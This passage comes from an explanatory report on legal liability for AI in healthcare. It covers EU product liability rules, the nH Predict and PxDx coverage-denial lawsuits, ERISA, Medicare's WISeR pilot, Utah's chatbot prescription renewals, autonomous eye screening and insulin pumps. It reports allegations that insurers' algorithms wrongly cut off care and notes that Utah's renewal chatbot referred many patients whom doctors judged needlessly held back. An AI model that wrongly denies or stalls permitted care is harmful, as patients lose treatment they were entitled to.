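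The best of these ideas is to hold whoever requires the tool responsible for it, because that places responsibility on the party with control. The broader shield, for physicians who used a product as intended, is riskier because it would remove the malpractice claim against them. If a state passed that shield while its courts still held that software isn't a product, or that a developer can't commit medical negligence, a patient could lose her claim against the doctor and have no claim against the developer to replace it. Legislators would need to let patients sue the developer first.

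Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that helps doctors and dentists facing negligence claims, made a similar complaint in Britain in a June 2026 paper calling for law reform. Phillips quotes its warning that clinicians risk becoming the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim, although they have little control over how the AI reaches its conclusions. Medical Protection has the same concern about triage algorithms and software that drafts medical notes. It asks Parliament to close the gap in product liability and cites the European Union as an example.

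Phillips is less sure that strict liability is the right approach. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce emphasised that negligence is flexible. It lets a court consider who owed the patient a duty, what standard applied and whether a breach caused the harm. This flexibility is useful when a hospital's settings caused the injury, because strict liability for the maker would not reach the hospital, which is most at fault, but it is much less useful to a patient who can't find out what the model did.

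Both doctors' organisations propose rules that would protect the doctors they represent, and the hospitals and device makers also argue for their own interests. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because the systems' "black box" nature makes flaws hard for a buyer to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

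Hospitals can reasonably say that they can't inspect the model. But they can inspect their own settings, and an outside vendor can't know that the night pharmacist is covering two sites. AdvaMed's objection is reasonable for low-risk products. For other products, if developers don't monitor their software and hospitals say they can't, failures may go unnoticed until a patient sues.

### The European rules from December 2026

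The European Union has removed several of the obstacles that American and British patients face. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive expressly includes software, including AI, in its definition of a product. No contract, including one with the hospital, can limit a developer's liability to the injured person. The developer also can't reduce what it owes by showing that someone else, such as a doctor who failed to override the AI, contributed to the harm, though it can try to recover part of the money from that person afterwards.

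The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove claims involving opaque models. If a patient shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It remains liable for defects introduced by its own updates. In most countries, however, it can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time.

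The new rules cover only products put on the market or into service after 9 December, so much of the software that European hospitals already use will stay under the old law. Patients also depend on their governments to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, and the courts can only interpret existing national law as generously as its wording allows.

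The directive mostly doesn't cover hospitals, because they use software and don't make it. A hospital that substantially modified a system, perhaps by retraining it on its own patients' data, might count as a manufacturer, but one that only changed a warning to a hard stop probably wouldn't. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue the users of AI as well as its makers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

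Patients who sue a European hospital therefore still rely on each country's ordinary rules about fault. Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization survey from November 2025 in which only four countries in the European region reported having liability standards for AI errors.

The withdrawn proposal would not have helped the woman with meningitis much. She already knows that the hospital's settings led to the block, but she can't prove that the block led to her deafness. The new directive may not solve that problem either, since a 37.5% chance is hard to call likely. She would do better in France, where courts compensate patients for a lost chance.

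## Who answers when an insurer's algorithm stops care?

A health insurer's denial can in practice decide whether a patient gets treatment, even though the insurer can truthfully argue that it settles only who pays. The woman who lost her hearing to meningitis is still free to have cochlear implants, but she would have to find the money before bone grows into her inner ear. If she can't, the denial will have kept her from having the surgery.

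An insurer's refusal to pay can stop care when it comes before or during treatment. If an insurer refuses the bill for last month's blood test, the patient has already had the test, but a patient learning to walk again in a nursing home needs the insurer to keep paying. If it stops, she can appeal, pay for the care herself or leave, and in Medicare she usually gets only about two days' notice.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

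Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that his Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that his records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July 2022, that someone appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover the later services, but it disputes most of the rest.

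Lokken's estate sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients and families joined. They say that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, made by its subsidiary naviHealth, instead of doctors. They say it compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care she will need. The allegations below appear in the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), and no court has decided whether any of them is true.

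| Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's answer |
| --- | --- |
| nH Predict decided coverage in place of doctors | It does not use the program to make coverage decisions |
| Employees had to follow the program or risk losing their jobs | Denied |
| Patients who won an appeal promptly got another denial | Denied |
| The company knew the program was inaccurate, because over 90% of denials were reversed on appeal | Denied |

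HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's forecast. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. An employee who had to meet that target for every patient could not allow anyone an extra day. If the target applied to her average across many patients, she could give one patient five more days as long as other patients' stays were five days shorter in total. Which version applied matters a great deal to the claim that the program replaced doctors, and the company's records should show which it was.

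UnitedHealth has said publicly that nH Predict is a guide that helps families and caregivers plan. According to the 2025 ruling, the company at first denied in court that it used the program at all. By 2026, it was arguing that older documents were irrelevant because it had not started using nH Predict until July 2019. These positions are consistent if the first denial referred only to coverage decisions.

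### What the patients may argue in court

Medicare patients normally have to finish a four-level appeals process before they can sue. None of the plaintiffs had done so, but Judge John Tunheim excused them in February 2025. He reasoned that patients who stop rehabilitation can suffer injuries that a later payment won't repair, and that the alleged cycle of denials would make the process futile. UnitedHealth had also allegedly paid the claims in the few appeals that got near the end, which left nothing for a court to review. At this stage, Tunheim had to assume the allegations were true.

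Preemption hurt the plaintiffs' case more. Congress made federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans replace state law, except state rules on licensing and solvency. Before 2003, they replaced only inconsistent state rules. Tunheim held that a state-law claim now fails if it regulates the same subject as a federal standard, even if the two are consistent.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
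| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The court only has to compare the company's conduct with its own documents |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith | Goes ahead | Same |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | The court would have to decide what care the plan owed |
| Insurance bad faith | Dismissed | The court would have to decide whether using nH Predict was reasonable |
| Three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes | Dismissed | Federal rules already govern how plans decide |

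UnitedHealth had told its members in writing that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The court can therefore consider whether doctors made the decisions, but not whether relying on the program was reasonable, which is what most people would want to know. UnitedHealth could protect itself against future claims of this kind by changing that wording.

HEALTH CARE un-covered calls the ruling a roadmap for lawyers suing other insurers, which is true only where the insurer made a similar promise. Tunheim dismissed the bad-faith claim, so the newsletter's suggestion that bad-faith exposure could increase the damages is wrong, or at least confusing. The surviving claim about good faith concerns how the company carried out its contract.

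Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of the savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, the incentives for the staff who recommended coverage, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. It may withhold the source code, the data and the program's rules. This division is sensible for a contract claim because the plaintiffs need to show who made the coverage decisions, and they can do that without showing that the forecasts were bad.

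Elkins also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise is suspicious, but 2020 is a poor baseline because insurers relaxed their approval rules for part of that year during the pandemic.

The latest dispute is about money. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers say damages could be measured by how much members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. If the plan was worth $10 a month less than members paid, someone who belonged for three years would recover $360. A member who never broke a bone would recover the same amount as one who left rehabilitation early and fell. As an alternative, the lawyers propose compensation for the breaches themselves.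 Overpayment is harder to show because many Medicare Advantage members pay no separate premium for their plan.

UnitedHealth wants to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. On 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed it to add that defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The company filed its new answer on 4 September. The latest filing in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker is another scheduling order, dated 18 September. The court had not certified a class by then, so the case still formally concerned only the named patients. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky, where *Scheduling Order* (2025) gives the plaintiffs until 22 December 2026 to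 file their final arguments for certifying a class.

### What the "90% error rate" measures

News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure is the share of appeals that succeeded. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800. On these numbers alone, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

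The 0.2% is probably too low for Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* gives the industry's figures:

- Requests: nearly 53 million
- Denials: 4.1 million (7.7%)
- Denials that patients or doctors appealed: 11.5%, or about 470,000
- Appeals that fully or partly succeeded: 80.7%, or about 380,000

About 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. How many of them were wrong depends on how they compare with the ones people appealed.

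| If unappealed denials would have failed on appeal | Wrong denials in total |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 380,000 |
| A tenth as often as the appealed ones | 670,000 |
| Half as often | 1.8 million |
| Just as often | 3.3 million |

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which suggests that the last row is too high. But a confused 91-year-old with no family nearby may have a strong case and never appeal. An insurer may also give in because fighting costs more than the care, and the plaintiffs in Minnesota allege that UnitedHealth gave in for tactical reasons.

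A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer or its software made a mistake. Axios' *Medicare Advantage plans denied 2M prior authorization requests* (2023) reports that KFF, which published similar figures for an earlier year, acknowledged that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents. If documents were missing, the insurer was right to refuse on the papers it had. The patient still waited for care she needed, but the fault may lie with whoever filled in the form.

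To find the real error rate, doctors would need to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did this in a 2022 report on denials from one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, which is a serious failure but far below 90%. At that rate, about 530,000 denials in 2024 would have been improper. The sample predates when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so judging the program would require a new review.

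Federal investigators have also looked at nursing-home stays. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that plans eventually approved about 95% of the denied stays that patients appealed, and 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. The two rates are similar enough that naviHealth doesn't stand out, and they suggest that insurers in general deny nursing-home care they can't defend when challenged.

Denial rates can mislead too. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026), from an association of osteopathic internists, cites KFF figures showing that UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate, at 12.8%, while Elevance Health denied only 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance received 3.0, so UnitedHealth issued 12.8 denials for every 100 members and Elevance issued 12.6. An insurer that requires approval for routine care will approve most requests and appear lenient, even though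 its members are refused just as often and their doctors have to submit three times as many requests.

### ERISA and the cost of a wrong denial

The woman with meningitis is 44, so she probably has insurance through an employer. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' health plans. It lets a patient sue for the benefit the plan wrongly denied, and sometimes for an order to stop a practice. The patient can't recover damages for physical harm the denial caused, or punitive damages.

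The Supreme Court held in *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987) that ERISA displaces state claims for insurance bad faith. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), it held that ERISA also displaced the claims of two patients who said they had suffered complications because their insurers refused to cover the care their doctors recommended.

*Corcoran v. United HealthCare* (1992) shows how hard this rule can be on patients. Florence Corcoran's doctor wanted her in hospital for the end of a high-risk pregnancy. United, which reviewed care for her employer's plan, instead authorised a nurse at home for ten hours a day. The fetus went into distress and died while no nurse was on duty. A federal appeals court accepted that United had made a medical decision, but held that ERISA barred the parents' wrongful death claim because United had made that decision as part of deciding benefits.

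If the woman with meningitis sues and wins after a year, a court can order her plan to pay for cochlear implants. By then, bone may have grown into her cochleas, and her surgeons may be unable to fit the implants. In that case the benefit would be worth almost nothing to her, and the court couldn't award her money for the hearing she might have had.

This also affects what an insurer stands to lose. Suppose it wrongly denies 100 treatments worth $10,000 each, and 12 patients appeal and win. It pays $120,000 and keeps $880,000. Because it must pay only what it owed, it has little financial reason to approve the other 88.

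There are serious reasons for the limits. Employers don't have to offer health insurance, and Congress wanted them to be able to run one national plan without following fifty sets of state rules. Large damages would also push insurers to approve useless or harmful treatment at all members' expense. But a modest fixed penalty for each improper denial, with a regulator checking a sample of the denials nobody appealed, would make insurers pay for errors without inviting million-dollar verdicts over refused scans.

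### What the treating doctor still owes the patient

Doctors are still subject to malpractice rules when an insurer refuses to pay. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a surgeon asked California's Medicaid program to cover eight more days in hospital for Lois Wickline after surgery on a blocked artery. The program approved four, and her doctors sent her home after the fourth without asking for more. Nine days later she was back in hospital, and surgeons eventually amputated her leg.

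She sued the state, but not the doctors. The appeals court overturned a verdict in her favour because her doctors, not the state, had decided to discharge her. It wrote that a doctor who complies "without protest" with a payer's limits, against his own medical judgment, can't avoid responsibility for the patient. It also said that a payer could be liable for defects in its system, such as arbitrarily ignoring appeals. Those remarks went further than the case required, since the witnesses agreed that the discharge had met the standard of care.

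*Wilson v. Blue Cross of Southern California* (1990) did not follow the harsher reading. Howard Wilson was in hospital with depression, drug dependency and anorexia, and his doctor thought he needed to stay three or four weeks. His insurer stopped paying after about ten days. He couldn't afford to stay, so he went home, and he killed himself less than three weeks later. His doctor hadn't appealed the insurer's decision, but the court held that this did not automatically free the insurer from liability. A jury could decide that the refusal to pay had been a substantial factor in his death.

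Under these cases, both the doctor and the payer can be responsible. But where ERISA applies, the patient often can't bring the kind of claim Wilson's family brought against the payer. The doctor may then be the only one left to sue, even though the doctor wanted to continue the treatment and the insurer ended it.

A doctor doesn't have to pay for the care herself, but she does have to tell the patient plainly that she still recommends it, explain what could happen without it, and help with an appeal that has a reasonable chance. She should ask for an urgent review if waiting is dangerous. If she discharges the patient anyway, she needs a defensible medical reason, and the insurer's refusal to pay isn't one. The surgeon in the meningitis case ought to write that bone may soon close the inner ear, because a reviewer who reads only "bilateral hearing loss" can't tell that eight weeks matter.

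The appeal figures make this duty more demanding. Only 11.5% of denials lead to an appeal, but four out of five appeals succeed at least in part, so a doctor who tells her patient that appealing is pointless is giving bad advice.

### Has a doctor who signs in 1.2 seconds decided anything?

A lawsuit against Cigna concerns a system called PxDx, which checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses that justify the procedure. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs allege that the doctors rejected claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

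Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes a defence of PxDx as an industry-standard review, similar to those Medicare's administrators have used for years. The case mostly concerns payment for tests and procedures that patients have already had, so PxDx delays care less directly than a decision to end rehabilitation does, though it may still discourage someone from having the next test.

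Three of the six plaintiffs named in the June 2024 version of the complaint could not challenge the use of PxDx because they had no connection to it. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd found no genuine dispute about that lack of connection, because a Cigna doctor had given evidence and the plaintiffs had offered none in reply. Courthouse News reports that Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, but let other plaintiffs proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA and California's unfair competition law.

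On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to Hoff (2026). Under the timetable both sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to respond.

The plan promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Drozd thought that interpreting this to include a director who merely "pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He was ruling on whether the plaintiffs had stated a valid claim, so Cigna can still contest what its doctors did.

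Speed alone doesn't prove that nobody made a decision. Physicians in the Singapore study dismissed most catheter reminders in under three seconds, and many of them may have been right, because they already knew the patient. Cigna's reviewer has never met the patient, and if he doesn't open the file, nothing in it can change his answer. At most he is endorsing a rule that someone wrote earlier for that type of claim. That is respectable if the rule is good, but he hasn't made a decision about the person whose claim he signs.

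For cheap tests, a rule may be the only sensible option. If a doctor spent five minutes on each of those 300,000 claims, it would take 25,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for twelve doctors. At $150 an hour, that would add $12.50 to the cost of each claim, which is a lot for a $50 test. An insurer that uses such a rule shouldn't promise a doctor's judgment when a doctor only signs the decision. It should publish the rule, tell patients that software applied it and offer a quick human review to anyone who objects.

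That doesn't work for rehabilitation, where the rule is a forecast based on other patients and a stay costs thousands of dollars. A doctor who reads the notes for ten minutes may still defer to the forecast because of automation bias. If she also has to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, reading the notes hardly matters. A court should look at how often reviewers depart from the program's estimate and what happens to those who do. This is one reason the incentive records in *Lokken* may be more revealing than the source code.

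California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The tool also can't base its output solely on data about groups of patients. California already required a competent licensed professional to make such denials, and the Cigna plaintiffs rely on that older rule. Arizona has since passed a law requiring a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgment.

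These state laws don't cover the plans that many large employers fund themselves, because ERISA protects those plans from state insurance law. On Tunheim's reasoning, a Medicare Advantage member probably couldn't use SB 1120 either. Medicare's own rules require a physician or other appropriate professional to review a medical-necessity denial, and they require the plan to consider the individual patient. But the government enforces those rules, so a patient who thinks her reviewer never read her file has to persuade an official to investigate.

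Insurers can also easily comply with a human review requirement without reviewing cases carefully. SB 1120 would be stronger if it required insurers to record which documents each reviewer opened, for how long, and how often the reviewer disagreed with the software. A minimum reading time would be a mistake, because reviewers would leave the file open without reading it.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

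Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required prior authorization for few services. As a result, it issued fewer than 150,000 denials in 2024, even though it denied 22.9% of requests, a far higher rate than the private plans did, according to KFF. It began to expand prior authorization in January 2026 with a pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

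In a Medicare pilot, private technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and arthroscopy for knee arthritis. Only a clinician can refuse a request. Doctors can treat the patient without submitting a request, but then they face a review before Medicare pays them. The pilot excludes emergency care and services where a significant delay would put patients at substantial risk, which is a much better way to choose services than by price alone.

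The companies earn a share of the money their reviews save. Medicare adjusts the payments for performance, and a company that refused everything would attract attention, but it still earns more by refusing a doubtful request than by approving it. The argument for paying this way is that some of these treatments are useless, and a reviewer on a flat fee would have no reason to look hard for them.

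*53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024*, from Becker's, suggests that the private plans' record could help Medicare judge whether the pilot is viable. The most important figure for patients is the time from first request to treatment, which average response times will understate. Suppose a company answers every request in three days, but refuses a patient's request twice for missing records before approving it the third time. If her doctor takes a week to gather the records after each refusal, she waits 23 days for approval, while the company reports that it answered all three requests on time.

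## Who answers when no clinician made the decision?

At Cigna a doctor signed each denial, though ProPublica reported that he spent 1.2 seconds on it. Some systems now treat patients without anyone signing off on the decision. A patient harmed by such a system may have no clinician to sue for malpractice and so has to find another defendant. How easily she can do that depends on what the maker, the regulator and the insurer arranged beforehand, which varies a lot.

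### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. Because the law lets only licensed professionals prescribe, the company needed an exemption. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for AI companies during a trial. The terms of Doctronic's exemption are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title.

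The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription, then asks about the drug's effectiveness and side effects, and about her other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Not all the drugs it can renew are low-risk. They include anticlotting drugs and corticosteroids as well as statins, according to Aaron and Robertson (2026) in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*.

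The software must refer cases that are complicated or have conflicting information to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to a doctor. But if the software can't match the patient's name or read the label, it only gives her an email address for technical support. No clinician would know she was waiting, and a patient with two days of a blood thinner left would have to find a doctor herself.

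Physician review shrinks in three stages:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month |

These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. By a standard rule of thumb, if reviewers see no dangerous renewals in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. After 1,250 clean cases, it could still be as high as 0.24%. Suppose that in phase three the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and two are dangerous. A 10% sample would catch one about every five months, after the patient had already received the drug.

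Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for authorising renewals, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided that the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The agreement leaves every legal remedy open to an injured patient, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state agencies. A patient could still sue the named doctor for lending his name, and he would presumably respond that he made no decision.

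Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. An insurer normally pays only if the policyholder is liable, so if a court enforced the disclaimer, the insurer would have little to pay.

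A court might well refuse to enforce it. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court struck down a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign before admitting him, partly because people who need care can't bargain over such terms. Utah's courts don't have to follow that decision. Doctronic would also struggle to use HeartWise's defence from the Alabama case, since no clinic makes the final decision about a renewal. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello said that courts haven't decided whether the company is responsible in the way a signing doctor would be, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

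### What the first results measure

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026, while doctors were still approving every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* give the percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

- The AI recommended renewal: 720
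- The first doctor wanted more information: 65 of the 720
- Neither of two doctors was satisfied: about 22 of the 720
- The AI referred the patient to a doctor: 280
- The doctor thought the referral too cautious: 87 of the 280

The 22 cases can't all be assumed to be injuries, because a doctor who asks for a recent blood test may find that it is normal. But the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. They could notice a bad answer more easily than a question the AI had failed to ask. The state has started an independent review, which would be more useful if the reviewers could also see patients' medical records.

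Utah has set minimum physician agreement rates for its newer pilots. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs physicians to agree with its system in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams, needs 95%. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The first reviewers agreed with Doctronic's renewals 91% of the time, which is too low for either newer pilot. Counting the second reviewers raises the figure to 97%, which would meet Nolla's requirement but not Legion's.

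Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would spare some of the 87 patients an unnecessary wait, but it would probably also let through a few more renewals that a doctor would have questioned. The state's AI office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was not rushing to reduce it. Whoever changes that setting decides which patients are affected by the system's errors, and no doctor makes that decision while examining a patient.

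In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who skip it may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because doctors were still reviewing everything (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but the board's main worry was what would happen afterward.

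The board is right that a renewal can be the only time a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse. But Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and if so, the chatbot's questions are an improvement. A fair trial would compare the system with how doctors handle renewals when they are busy. After about three months, the state reported no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

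Utah has since gone further by letting Nolla's app, which began prescribing in October 2026, issue a patient's first prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each of these prescriptions carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. The agreements for Nolla and two other new pilots do not protect the companies or their clinicians from lawsuits, and they leave the professional standard of care unchanged, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

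Federal law could still change this. The FDA told Politico in January that the program was outside its authority, but some experts told the Associated Press that Doctronic's software directly affects medical decisions and therefore needs federal oversight (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions*, 2026).

### An eye test whose maker accepts liability

The oldest and clearest of these arrangements is in diabetic eye screening. Diabetes can damage the retina for years before a patient notices, so patients need regular eye examinations, which many never get. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), which reads photographs of the retina and gives a result that no eye doctor has to interpret. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic takes the photographs, and the software returns one of two results: refer the patient to a specialist, or test her again in twelve months.

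The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the device's output when a clinic uses it as the label requires. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, argued in a 2020 article with Danny Tobey and Danton Char that it would be wrong to blame a family doctor for a diagnosis she isn't qualified to make. The argument is persuasive, since she bought the device because she can't read a retina and so can't catch its mistakes.

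The promise covers less than it seems to, because a missed case is not in itself proof that the device was defective. In the trial behind the authorisation, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the device detected 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of those without it. At those rates, if a clinic screened 1,000 patients and 200 had the disease, the device would miss about 25 of them and refer 84 people who didn't have it. Each of the 25 would be told to come back in a year. The FDA knew that the device would miss about one case in eight when it authorised it, so a patient who lost sight during that year would still have to show that something went wrong beyond the expected error rate.

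The clinic keeps some responsibility too. The label excludes patients who already have symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, because they need an eye doctor whatever the photograph shows. The maker's promise would not cover a clinic that screened such a patient anyway. The cardiologist in *Sampson* accused the Alabama clinic of making the same mistake.

The fair comparison is with patients who get no examination. Risa Wolf of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye test during a clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group had the test, while only 22% of the second group had an eye examination within six months. Of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result, 16 saw a specialist. The other nine went without care even though the warning was correct or at least erred on the side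 of caution, and the maker's insurance does not address this problem.

### Pumps that hold back insulin

People with type 1 diabetes have given machines more control over treatment than almost any other patients. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts the insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or death within hours, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Tandem's Control-IQ system, which the FDA authorised in 2019, predicts the wearer's glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode it acts on the prediction like this:

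| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
| --- | --- |
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps the programmed rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also add a partial correction dose, at most once an hour |

In a six-month randomised trial of 168 patients, published in 2019, patients using the system increased their time in the healthy range from 61% to 71%, or about two and a half more hours a day. The comparison group stayed at 59%. No clinician could make the system's overnight adjustments by hand.

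The manufacturer of an automated insulin pump chooses the thresholds, the doctor and patient choose the background rate and how much insulin covers a meal, and the patient enters what she eats. She can also switch the automation off, so she is best placed to step in, at least while she is awake. Medtronic designed an earlier pump, the MiniMed 530G, to respond to low glucose at night even if nobody woke up. It stopped the insulin and sounded an alarm when glucose fell too low, then resumed the insulin after two hours if nobody responded. The ceftriaxone block in the meningitis case had no such time limit.

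A patient harmed by a badly chosen dose setting has an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor. If a device caused the harm, she has to work out which company's device was at fault. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors were giving falsely low readings, and it had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. Not everyone who uses such a sensor has an automated pump, but a pump that relies on a falsely low reading will withhold insulin as designed, so the pump company can blame the sensor company.

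Patients' ability to sue also depends on how regulators reviewed the device. Medtronic's automated pumps have premarket approval, so *Riegel* blocks many state-law claims about their design. Control-IQ went through a less demanding review, so its users can probably bring more claims.

| | Prescription renewals | Eye screening | Insulin pumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the rules | Doctronic, within limits agreed with Utah | The maker, within the FDA's authorisation | The maker, with doses from doctor and patient |
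| Who can step in | Patient or pharmacist; later, a reviewing doctor | Clinic staff, if they notice symptoms | The wearer or a parent |
| Who pays | Untested; the company is insured but disclaims liability | The maker, if the clinic follows the label | The maker for a defect, the doctor for careless settings |

### Triage before anyone has seen the patient

Triage software sorts patients by urgency. It does not refuse anyone care, but patients with low scores wait longer. If it rates a patient as less urgent than she is, an error called under-triage, she waits longer to see the clinician who might have corrected the score.

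Human triage is a weaker standard than most patients would guess. In a 2023 study, Dana Sax and her colleagues examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments. Nurses using the usual five-level scale under-triaged 3.3% of visits, or about 175,000. Most visits aren't emergencies, though, and among patients who turned out to need an intervention to stabilise them, the nurses had rated only 65.9% as high-urgency.

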